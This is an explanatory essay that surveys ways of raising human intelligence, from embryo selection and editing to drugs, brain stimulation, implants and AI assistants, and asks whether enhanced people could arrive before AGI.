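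Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025), in *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*, replied that the technology involves considerable risk for uncertain benefit. Visscher and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that researchers know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty and that editing on this scale might be about 30 years away. They also calculated that if the two most important of the ten heart-disease variants turned out not to be causal, the predicted reduction in risk, measured as a ratio, would shrink by more than two-thirds. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, put its criticism under the heading "Eugenics in Nature" in its post *Briefly Noted*. It objected to the project itself, so better data would not answer its criticism as it would the scientists'.

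### From an engineered cell to a child

Making an embryo from a stem cell with the desired genome would also require setting the chemical marks on its DNA, which help determine which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm carry particular patterns of these marks that stem cells lack. Some genes need different marks depending on which parent they came from, and mistakes can kill an embryo or cause severe disease. TsviBT considers setting the marks correctly the main bottleneck. Iterated embryo selection would require this in every round, whereas the other methods could require it only at the end.

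In vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory, is the usual proposed solution. By 2016, Japanese researchers had grown mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in a dish and bred healthy pups from them. Human eggs take much longer to develop, and by the end of 2025 no laboratory had reported a usable one grown from stem cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi, who led the mouse work, told The Guardian in July 2025 that he was about seven years from making viable human eggs or sperm. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which draws on data from 2016 and 2017, had reported that researchers were talking about five or ten years.

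In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a different approach. They replaced the nucleus of a donor egg with one from a skin cell, then induced the egg to discard half its chromosomes. Of the 82 eggs they made this way and fertilised, about 9% developed to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, and these had abnormal chromosomes. The eggs had shed chromosomes more or less at random, without the pairing that occurs in natural meiosis.

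Cloning could avoid the need to make eggs or sperm from engineered cells. A laboratory would move the nucleus of an engineered cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, then let the egg develop. In other mammals, clones often die before or soon after birth, partly because the epigenetic marks that control gene activity are wrong, so cloning faces the same obstacle.

### Editing accuracy in 2026

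Directly editing an embryo avoids that obstacle, because the embryo already has the right marks. Until recently the results were very bad. Standard CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, but human embryos often lose a large piece of a chromosome or a whole one in the process. Base editing changes one letter while cutting only one strand.

*Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) reported a large improvement. The team, from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol. When they injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the 77 cells they examined, from 13 embryos, had the change in both copies of the gene, 23% in one and 16% in neither. They found no large deletions. When they instead injected the instructions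 for making the editor, none of 19 embryos developed beyond the first few cell divisions.

The peer-reviewed version, which Nature published in September, is less encouraging. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), the researchers did find large deletions, though far fewer than with standard CRISPR, and the editor also altered other sites as the embryos grew. Egli concluded that clinics cannot currently use the technique safely. These results support the Hastings Center's *Off Target*, which had already criticised the team for releasing the work before peer review because the coverage could make the technology appear safer than the evidence supported.

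Both versions also reported mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells carry different edits. In the June data, seven of the nine embryos that the team checked cell by cell were mosaic. A clinic tests only a few cells, so it could approve an embryo whose other cells carry a dangerous error. Editing more sites makes mosaicism much worse. If each site independently had the 61% success rate for PCSK9, fewer than 1% of cells would have both copies changed at all ten of ten sites, and practically none would at all of a hundred.

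### Companies and the calls for a moratorium

Investors have funded embryo editing despite these problems. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who left Oregon Health & Science University in June 2025 to help launch the company e184 Repro, told Undark magazine (2026) that in six years he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take embryo editing to the clinic until several start-ups appeared in 2025. Two of the other start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, say they aim to prevent disease.

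Nucleus Genomics, which already sells embryo scores, hopes to bring editing into clinics as part of "a full 'Genetic Optimization' stack", according to a company quote in Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*. Its chief clinical officer was an author of the Columbia study, and The New York Times (2026) reports that Nucleus will support the next stage of the research. The US government does not fund this kind of research on human embryos, so a company with a commercial interest in the results is helping to pay for the work that will show whether editing can be safe.

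The June results also prompted calls for delay. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, asked for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. Devyn Smith and Tim Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued against any use for at least ten years, citing unproven safety, a lack of medical need, and unresolved ethical and governance questions. The argument about medical need is strong for single-gene diseases, because most at-risk couples can choose an unaffected embryo instead. It is weaker for intelligence, because selection achieves so little, although the potential benefit there is not medical.

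Other scientists think the outlook has changed. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles, told Katie Hunt (*New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, 2026) that she had considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier, but that the new work restored the possibility of using it for treatment. Making one accurate edit to prevent a disease now looks plausible within a decade or two. Strong augmentation by editing would need hundreds of accurate edits, and nothing published in 2026 comes close to that.

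### Whether the effects keep adding up

Even if researchers solved all of these laboratory problems, the predicted 50 points would still depend on the effects of many variants adding up in a genome unlike any that has existed. Visscher and colleagues report that most genetic variation behaves this way in human data and in selection experiments on other organisms. But people who carry many unusual combinations at once are too rare to study, so a harmful interaction among those variants could go unnoticed.

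Proponents can answer that such a genome would be less strange than it sounds. If 10,000 variants had equal effects and each had a frequency of one half, an average person would carry 10,000 of the 20,000 possible helpful copies, and someone ten standard deviations above average would carry about 10,700. All of these variants would already be common in healthy people, which makes a sudden breakdown less likely but doesn't guarantee that the last few hundred copies would add as much as the first.

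Uncertainty about which variants are causal is a bigger problem for editing than for selection. Selection acts on long stretches of DNA, so the causal variant is usually inherited along with the variant that marks it. Editing changes only the chosen letter, so if that letter is just a marker, the edit does nothing for intelligence and may have other effects.

Variants that affect several traits are a problem for every method. Natural selection has kept many variants with large effects rare, which suggests that on average they do harm. TsviBT discusses a more general version of this worry, which he calls Algernon's law, that evolution should already have made any simple change to the brain that raised intelligence without reducing reproduction. The usual reply is that the drawbacks may no longer matter. For example, a brain that needs more food was a burden during famines but isn't in a rich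 country. This reply works for some variants, but nobody knows what most of them do. A laboratory could also select against known disease risks, which would reduce the gain in intelligence, but it couldn't select against a harm that no study had measured.

Visscher and colleagues mention a cautious rule of creating only combinations of protective variants that probably already occur in somebody alive. Applied to intelligence, this rule would allow many more people to reach the top of the present range but not to exceed it.

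### What an IQ of 200 would mean

About one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 if the bell curve held that far, and no test could confirm the score. When someone predicts that a genome will produce an IQ of 200, they mean that the estimated effects of its variants add up to 100 points above average, which doesn't measure what the person could understand or invent.

Individual children would also differ widely from the prediction. If the 12% score worked exactly as TsviBT calculates, children with the extra 50 points would have an average IQ of 150, with a standard deviation of about 14. About one in six would fall below 136, and about one in 5,000 would nominally exceed 200. A large programme could therefore produce a few people beyond any level yet seen without aiming for an average of 200. People could recognise them only by what they did, such as solving problems no one else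 had solved.

### The evidence from breeding

Animal and plant breeders have repeatedly pushed traits far beyond their original range, which is the best evidence that genetic effects can keep adding up. In 1896 the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oil content. The kernels went from about 5% oil to more than 20% after roughly a hundred generations, far more than any plant in the original field contained. Canadian researchers raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 commercial strain on the same feed, and the 2005 birds were more than four times as heavy at eight weeks. The breeders didn't need to know which genes they were changing in either case.

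Fast-growing strains of the same chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers have to restrict the feed of breeding birds to keep them healthy and fertile. Farmers may accept this in return for cheap meat, but parents wouldn't accept anything similar in a child. Selecting for health as well would help. Commercial breeders increasingly do this, but usually only after a problem has appeared in living animals.

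Breeders can also weigh a chicken of any size, but there is no equivalent measure for intelligence. In the 1920s and 1930s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats that learned a maze with very few errors. Lloyd Searle later found that these "maze-bright" rats were not generally better learners and differed from the "maze-dull" ones largely in motivation and in how they reacted to the apparatus. Polygenic scores for intelligence draw on broader evidence than one maze, but an intense enough breeding programme could still partly select for whatever the tests measure besides thinking.

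Finally, breeders raise each generation and see how it turns out before they choose the parents of the next. They also use the results to correct their genetic predictions, which lose accuracy as the population changes. Iterated selection in a laboratory is fast because it skips this step. None of the intermediate embryos grows up, so nobody could discover in round three that the score had stopped predicting intelligence or that selecting on it had begun to cause harm. A more careful programme would stop after the first 15 or 20 points to see how the children developed before going further, but each check would take most of a childhood.

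## Raising intelligence in adults

A child born from a selected or edited embryo could not start doing research for about twenty years. An adult method could help scientists already at work, so it appeals most to people who expect AGI soon. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page from If Anyone Builds It meant to recruit biotechnologists and funders, expresses hope for researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein". Its reading list has seven works on changing genes before birth and only two on adults, one of which it describes as speculation.

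One advantage of adult methods is that scientists can test them in ordinary randomised trials. Reviews of these trials usually report a standardised effect, which is the difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.2 would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, a gain of 3 points on the IQ scale. Strong augmentation, a gain of 30 to 50 points, would need an effect of 2.0 to 3.3.

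### Stimulants and modafinil

Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, which treat attention deficit disorder, increase dopamine and noradrenaline activity in the brain. Modafinil keeps people with narcolepsy awake, by a mechanism pharmacologists understand less well. The benefits are small in healthy people who have slept normally. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies and found an average effect of 0.12 for modafinil, 0.21 for methylphenidate and none for dextroamphetamine. Methylphenidate's largest effects were on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). An earlier meta-analysis, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, covered 1,409 participants and also found modest benefits, though some of these were probably inflated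 because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

Most such studies use short tests of a single ability. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, set people a harder problem. Given items with different weights and values, participants had up to four minutes to find the most valuable combination within a knapsack's weight limit. Each of the 40 adults tried eight of these puzzles, twice each, in four sessions, one on each of the three drugs and one on a placebo.

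Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine clearly made people work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Modafinil's effect on effort was smaller and could have been chance. But on all three drugs, each move added less value, apparently because people searched more randomly, and they ended with slightly worse knapsacks. Their chance of finding the best answer did not change significantly.

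People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. Drugs with this effect would be poorly suited to helping the best researchers, but the finding comes from 40 people and one kind of puzzle, and it needs replicating.

*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) tested the drug in conditions closer to how students use it. Seventy-five students read four short texts and sat an exam on them the next day. Those who took 20 mg before studying averaged 6.6 out of ten, those who took it before the exam averaged 7.0, and those who took only placebos averaged 6.4. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the trial is too small to justify such an unqualified title. With about 25 people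 in a group, it would often miss any effect smaller than 0.8 standard deviations, and the gap between 7.0 and 6.4 is only about 0.4. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely but is compatible with the small one in the meta-analyses.

Supplements have done no better. According to *SRG 4*, Branwen said in 2014 that he would not be surprised if creatine gave normal people 3 IQ points. Sandkühler and colleagues tested it on 123 people in 2023 and estimated gains of about 1 point on a reasoning test and 2.5 on a memory test, neither clearly different from zero.

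TsviBT suggests looking for much more powerful drugs that would switch on whole networks of genes, such as those that let children learn so quickly. He says he hasn't looked into the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. It may also be impossible to restore some of the long-range connections that a brain prunes in childhood.

### Electrical stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes one or two milliamps through the scalp for ten to thirty minutes, usually over the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps people hold information in mind and work on it. The current is too weak to make neurons fire on its own, but researchers hope it makes them slightly more excitable, so that people learn more from what they practise during the stimulation.

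*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 randomised trials in which everyone did the same training but only some people received a real current. The average effect of the current was 0.19. The effect was 0.42 on tasks that people had practised and 0.13 on other tests of working memory. The confidence interval for those other tests ran from −0.04 to 0.30, so the true benefit there could be zero. The reviewers rated only one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias.

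Stimulating the vagus nerve through the skin of the ear appears more effective than direct current stimulation. Liu and Li (2026), in *Sorting the mind*, pooled 30 studies with more than 1,500 participants and found an average effect of 0.41 on cognitive tests. But the studies averaged only about fifty people each, and the effect on working memory and attention was 0.19, the same as the overall effect of direct current.

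These averages may also hide differences in who benefits. *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (2025) found that stimulation with a randomly fluctuating current improved calculation learning in people whose weak connections between frontal and parietal regions predicted that they would learn poorly. Like the knapsack study, this suggests that some methods help people who are doing badly more than those who are doing well.

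The last column of the table below converts each effect to the IQ scale for comparison. None of the studies found a gain of that size on a full IQ test, and the drug effects end when the dose wears off.

| Method | Evidence | Average effect | Same effect in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 studies (Roberts and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 studies (Roberts and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3 |
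| Direct current with training, practised tasks | 9 trials (Wang and colleagues) | 0.42 | 6 |
| Direct current with training, unpractised memory tasks | 19 trials (Wang and colleagues) | 0.13 (may be zero) | 2 |
| Vagus nerve stimulation | 30 studies (Liu and Li) | 0.41 | 6 |

### Cognitive training

People get much better at almost any mental task with practice, but the improvement mostly doesn't carry over to other tasks. In the late 1970s, a student known as S.F. practised repeating strings of digits for more than 200 hours and raised his limit from 7 digits to 79. He was a runner and had learned to remember digits as race times. This method didn't work for letters, and when psychologists tested him on consonants, he managed about six.

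Hopes for something more general revived in 2008, when Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that training on the n-back task raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence. In this task, people watch or hear a sequence and must notice when an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. In 2016, however, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications and found that people who had trained their working memory improved on similar memory tasks, but did not reliably beat control groups who had done another activity in reasoning, reading or arithmetic. The choice of control group matters because people who know they are in a brain-training study may try harder at the second test. The largest experiment, which Adrian Owen and colleagues ran with 11,430 viewers of a BBC programme in 2010, also found that six weeks of training did not improve performance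 on untrained tasks.

Schooling is a partial exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from data on more than 600,000 people, that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. It is unclear how much of this gain is in general ability and how much is in particular skills the tests include. In any case, the researchers whom advocates most want to augment have already had about twenty years of schooling.

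### Brain-computer interfaces

An implant picks up electrical activity through electrodes in or on the brain, and a computer translates the activity into movement or speech. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, and by early 2026 about twenty people with severe paralysis had received one. The first, Noland Arbaugh, got his in January 2024 and moves a cursor by intending to move his hand. Engineers measure the speed of cursor control in bits per second, using a game in which the user clicks on target squares in a grid. On a grid of about a thousand squares, each correct click conveys 10 bits. Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second, a little less than one correct click each second, while able-bodied people using a mouse reach about 10. He reached that speed even though most of the threads had pulled back out of his brain tissue, so speed evidently isn't proportional to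 the number of working electrodes.

Other teams have decoded speech, which runs at about 160 words a minute in ordinary conversation. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of illness, though the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues in California used 256 electrodes to reach 97.5% accuracy at roughly half that speed.

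These are enormous improvements for their users, but they bring them back towards what a healthy person does with a hand or a mouth, and there are reasons to doubt that the same approach could go further. A paralysed person's motor cortex still produces the commands for movement. Engineers can choose a target, ask the person to try to move towards it, and record what the neurons do. Because they know the intended movement, they can adjust the decoder until the cursor reaches the target. Nobody knows what pattern of activity would amount to a better idea, so engineers would have no such target when adjusting a device to improve thinking. TsviBT says the fundamental problem with joining brains to computers is that programmers don't know how to write code whose output would be useful to a mind.

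The nearest thing to an exception is a 2018 study of memory. Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity from the hippocampus of epilepsy patients as the patients memorised images, identified the patterns that preceded correct answers, and played those patterns back through the same electrodes. Recall improved by about 35%. The researchers had a target for stimulation because each patient had supplied examples of successful recall. The result is promising for people with failing memories, but the method depends on the brain having already performed the task well at least some of the time.

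According to *SRG 4*'s summary, Bostrom worries about the surgical risks and also argues that the brain is probably limited by something other than how fast information enters and leaves it. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister later estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while people's deliberate actions, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, express about 10 bits per second. If that is roughly right, a healthy person with a perfect implant would still be limited by the speed of their own thinking. Implants that offer perfect recall or fast arithmetic would also have to be much better than a phone to justify brain surgery.

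TsviBT's own hope is to connect brain tissue to more brain tissue, either between distant regions of one brain or between two people. Neurons already organise themselves around signals from other neurons, so engineers would not have to understand the neural code. Bostrom objects to "downloading" knowledge from one brain to another because every brain represents concepts in its own way, which also counts against connecting two people. Two brains might still slowly learn to use each other's signals, but nobody has shown that this would work better than talking.

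The hardware is also far off. TsviBT estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections. Present implants have fewer than ten thousand, and electrodes tend to kill neurons where they go in. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand channels to a million would take ten doublings, or about seventy years. Well-funded companies may well be faster.

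### Editing genes in the adult brain

In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, Denecke and Korpan (2023) proposed the adult method with the largest predicted gains, which is to change hundreds or thousands of DNA variants in a living person's brain cells. Like embryo editing, this relies on adding up many small effects, which they estimated at about 0.2 IQ points per variant.

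The preferred tool is the prime editor, which can replace up to about a hundred letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Doctors would inject tiny bubbles of fat into a vein, similar to those in the mRNA vaccines for Covid. Each bubble would carry instructions for making the editor and a guide to the place in the genome it should change. A peptide on the outside would let the bubbles cross from the blood into the brain through a route that cells normally use for cholesterol. The brain cells would then build the editor.

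To estimate the gain, Denecke and Korpan began with perfect edits in an embryo, which they thought would add at most about 30 points with the genetic data then available. They then made a series of deductions for working on an adult. Half of the edits would fail. The rest would have half their usual effect, because development is over. Prime editors can reach only 90% of the variants, 2% lie in protein-coding regions where an error would be too dangerous, and stray edits would cost another 5% of the benefit:

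**0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21**

That leaves about 6 points. Their headline gain of more than 100 points assumes 2,500 edits and a genetic database with intelligence scores for three million people, while the existing database had scores for about 135,000. They still expected more than 15 points from a tenth as many edits. TsviBT, who is sympathetic, gives 30 to 45 points as an optimistic upper limit.

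Delivery is the most immediate obstacle. The brain has some 200 billion cells, by their count, and most fat bubbles injected into the blood end up in the liver. Viruses are better at entering cells, but the immune system learns to destroy them, which makes it hard to give the many doses that hundreds of edits would probably require. A laboratory manager who works on engineered immune cells commented on the post, which Denecke wrote under the name GeneSmith. The manager thought choosing and making the edits would be relatively easy, and the hard part was delivering the editors inside a living body at any scale.

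The number of edits that can be made at once is another limit. The most simultaneous edits that Denecke and Korpan found in published work were 31 with base editors and three with prime editors, in a cell line that is unusually easy to edit. If 31 average edits reached every brain cell and each had half its usual effect, the gain would be about 3 IQ points.

The assumption that edits keep half their effect matters most, and it is a guess. Genetic studies compare people who have differed since conception, so they can't distinguish a variant that helps the adult brain work from one that helped it grow. Activity of the gene *DCX*, which young neurons use as they migrate, falls about eightyfold between the second trimester and the age of 27, and editing the DNA that controls it in an adult would probably do nothing. Denecke and Korpan reply that about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the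 adult brain, and that the genes involved in synapses stay active for life. Edits could therefore change something, but a gene that is active in adults can still have had most of its effect on intelligence before birth. One critic of GeneSmith put the share of adult cognition that doesn't depend on development at perhaps 1 to 20%. If edits kept only that share of their usual effect, the estimated gain would fall from 100 points to between 2 and 40.

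An adult method would not necessarily arrive sooner than a generation of children could grow up. *FAQ* points out that each volunteer would provide one data point after perhaps a year, that practice would inflate scores on any repeated test, and that animals are little use for testing anything except safety. Its author works on embryo methods, which gives him a reason to see difficulties in adult ones, but he says he would probably switch if somebody funded adult research on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

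### Whole brain emulation

Emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program, which engineers could then speed up, copy and modify. In 2024 a large consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not record how strongly each connection acts or how it changes. TsviBT says that scientists have some grasp of what happens in a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take longer than about five seconds, which thinking and learning depend on. He also worries that engineers would fill the gaps with whatever made the program run, and that the resulting mind might not keep human values. One commenter cited a prediction market that gave a 48% chance of emulation by 2039, but another replied that such markets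 are not very informative about events more than a year away. Even if emulation worked, it would produce a digital copy and leave the original person no more intelligent.

### AI assistants

AI assistants belong to Engelbart's tradition of better tools, since they don't change the brain itself. One reader of TsviBT's overview said ChatGPT let him write more complicated programs because he could give it parts of the problem and keep his working memory for the rest.

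Less skilled people often gain the most from AI assistance. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best ones became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. AI can even slow experts down. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, though they believed that it had made them 20% faster. METR's early-2026 follow-up with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up, but the comparison was unreliable because many programmers were by then unwilling to do tasks without AI.

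Whether people keep the gain without the tool seems to depend on how they use it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on an exam they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, but it didn't raise exam results either. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) studied 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. But the customer-support agents who had used their system for a while still worked faster during outages than they had before using it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.

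A person with an AI also does not always outperform the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of 0.23. Working together improved results when the person alone was better than the AI, and worsened them when the AI alone was better. In a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of written medical cases. Members of the public who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without the models, partly because they left out symptoms or did not use the model's correct suggestions.

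Both of those studies used systems that have since been surpassed. Newer models may get better results with a confused user, but they also outperform people at more kinds of work. A similar shift happened earlier in chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had machines, because the amateurs were better at deciding when to trust which program. Chess engines are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

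## Whether augmentation could precede or replace artificial general intelligence

Advocates of augmentation know that a genetically enhanced child would take decades to become useful, and that AI companies hope to build AGI within a few years. Some argue that enhanced people should come first, even if governments have to hold AI back. They also think a world with enough brilliant people would have little reason to build AGI.

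### The case for putting augmentation first

The argument that augmentation could precede AGI has three premises:

1. Strong augmentation is feasible.
2. It matures before AGI, or somebody delays AGI until it has matured.
3. Enhanced people then work on the problems that decide how AGI turns out, and solve them in time.

Genetic methods might satisfy the feasibility premise, though nobody has demonstrated one that gives large gains. Adult methods are further from doing so.

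Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known people to argue that smarter humans could help solve AI alignment. They make the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a working solution from one that only sounds clever. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose this kind of mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built on a mistaken theory to kill everyone, so researchers would have to get the theory right beforehand. Einstein did something like this when he worked out general relativity from very little evidence. They hope that people one or two steps beyond him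 could do it more reliably, partly because such people would notice when they were fooling themselves.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to solve a problem the best human researchers cannot solve would already be dangerous, and that those researchers could not check its answer. This objection is strong if alignment takes one great insight, but weaker if the work divides into pieces that people can check one at a time, because AI could then do much of what advocates of augmentation want from enhanced researchers, decades sooner.

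TsviBT came to augmentation after about a decade of research on alignment. In the comments on *New cause area*, he says that an extra dollar would do more good supporting augmentation or a global ban on AGI research than supporting alignment research. He isn't sure that enhanced people would solve alignment. They might instead find a way to keep a ban in force, or improve society's decisions enough that nobody wanted to take the risk of building AGI.

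Nick Bostrom made a milder version of this argument in a 2014 essay for The Conversation. He thought the arrival of machine superintelligence would probably go better with "a more competent breed of human" in charge, but he did not say that unenhanced people were bound to fail, or ask anyone to stop working on AI. The timing also looked easier then. Bostrom cited a survey of leading AI researchers that gave a 50% chance that, by 2050, a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Children born in the 2020s would be adults by then.

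### The earliest date for an enhanced generation

In 2025, Katsuhiko Hayashi estimated that it would take seven years to produce viable human eggs or sperm, but that is only one part of the technology. Researchers would also have to make many rounds of selection or editing work and test the result for safety. Suppose, generously, that the first strongly enhanced children are born in 2036. A critic of *New cause area* thought that such children would need 20 to 25 years to become active researchers. TsviBT preferred 15 to 20, since John von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. Together these estimates give a range of 2051 to 2061. The later dates are more realistic for a plan that needs many researchers, not just the most precocious one.

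*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), a post on TsviBT's blog, models how long the enhanced people would then take to solve alignment. It assumes that nobody solves it in the first 20 years after the enhancement method exists, and that the enhanced people then have to complete ten stages of research, each taking two years on average. The stages come one after another, so adding people would not let them skip ahead. On average, the model has alignment solved 40 years after the method is created, or in 2076 if the method is ready in 2036.

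An adult method would skip the childhood, but TsviBT expects that developing one would probably take decades too.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

Recent forecasts use "AGI" to mean different things. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of three forecasts, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, which makes the prediction hard to score a year later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the automation of programming, which is narrower. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports the latest estimate from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. An older survey of 2,778 AI researchers, described in ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, asked about machines that outperform people at everything.

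| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date | Age of a child born in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benaich, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 | not yet born |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | mid-2028 (median) | not yet born |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | not yet born |
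| Researchers, October 2023 | Machines outperform people at all tasks | 2047 (even odds) | 11 |
| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 (median) | 14 |

The 2050 date comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Answers to surveys like these depend heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers who gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks by 2047 did not give the same chance to full automation of all occupations until 2116.

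In December 2025 Hassabis told the news site Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, but he now expects it within three, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously. The same article reports that he has proposed a demanding test for AGI, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. If a machine passed in 2029, it would have repeated the achievement that Yudkowsky and Soares use as their model of what enhanced people could do, before anyone had produced an enhanced child.

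Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming was late 2029 until he revised it in April. He had estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every five and a half months, and he changed this to four months. A company could automate its programming and still depend on people for research ideas, so his date is not a forecast for AGI, though automated programming may be an early sign of it.

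A small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026 shows how far opinion has moved. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training. Some 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. About half also thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so many of them must either expect one soon or have been unsure what counted as AGI. Superintelligence is closer to what TsviBT means by AGI, and only about 13% thought it could take more than 25 years.

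Forecasters' track record is another reason not to rely on the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. These errors make a median of 2050 look less cautious than it first appears, although errors over 18 months can't establish when a system will be able to do everything.

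TsviBT doesn't think anyone should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. He argues in *FAQ* that current systems mostly copy skills that people have already demonstrated, which would explain how they improved so quickly without much original thinking. He says they still need far more examples than people do and are worse at inventing useful concepts. He also expects automated coding to speed up the most important research only a little, because coding isn't what holds that research back.

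A commenter on the post replied that a model can learn skills nobody has demonstrated if developers train it on tasks that reward correct results, since people can set a task without knowing how to do it. This weakens the copying explanation. But he still expected a slow transition. He thought models might be able to build their own successors without human help by about 2031, but that each round of learning would require training a new model, and that fast self-improvement could plausibly be many years further off. If so, systems that meet Hassabis's definition could exist long before the kind that TsviBT fears, though nobody knows how long, and enhanced people might still arrive in time.

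### The odds of growing up in time

A hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If the rate stays constant at *h*, the chance of no AGI within *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Over 25 years, that chance is about 28% if the hazard rate is 5% a year and about 7% if it is 10%.

Twenty-five years would be enough only if clinics could begin now. The table adds 10 years to develop the method, then another 15 for the enhanced people to do their research.

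| Years without AGI | At 3% a year | At 5% a year | At 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 47% | 28% | 7% |
| 35 | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 50 | 22% | 8% | 0.5% |

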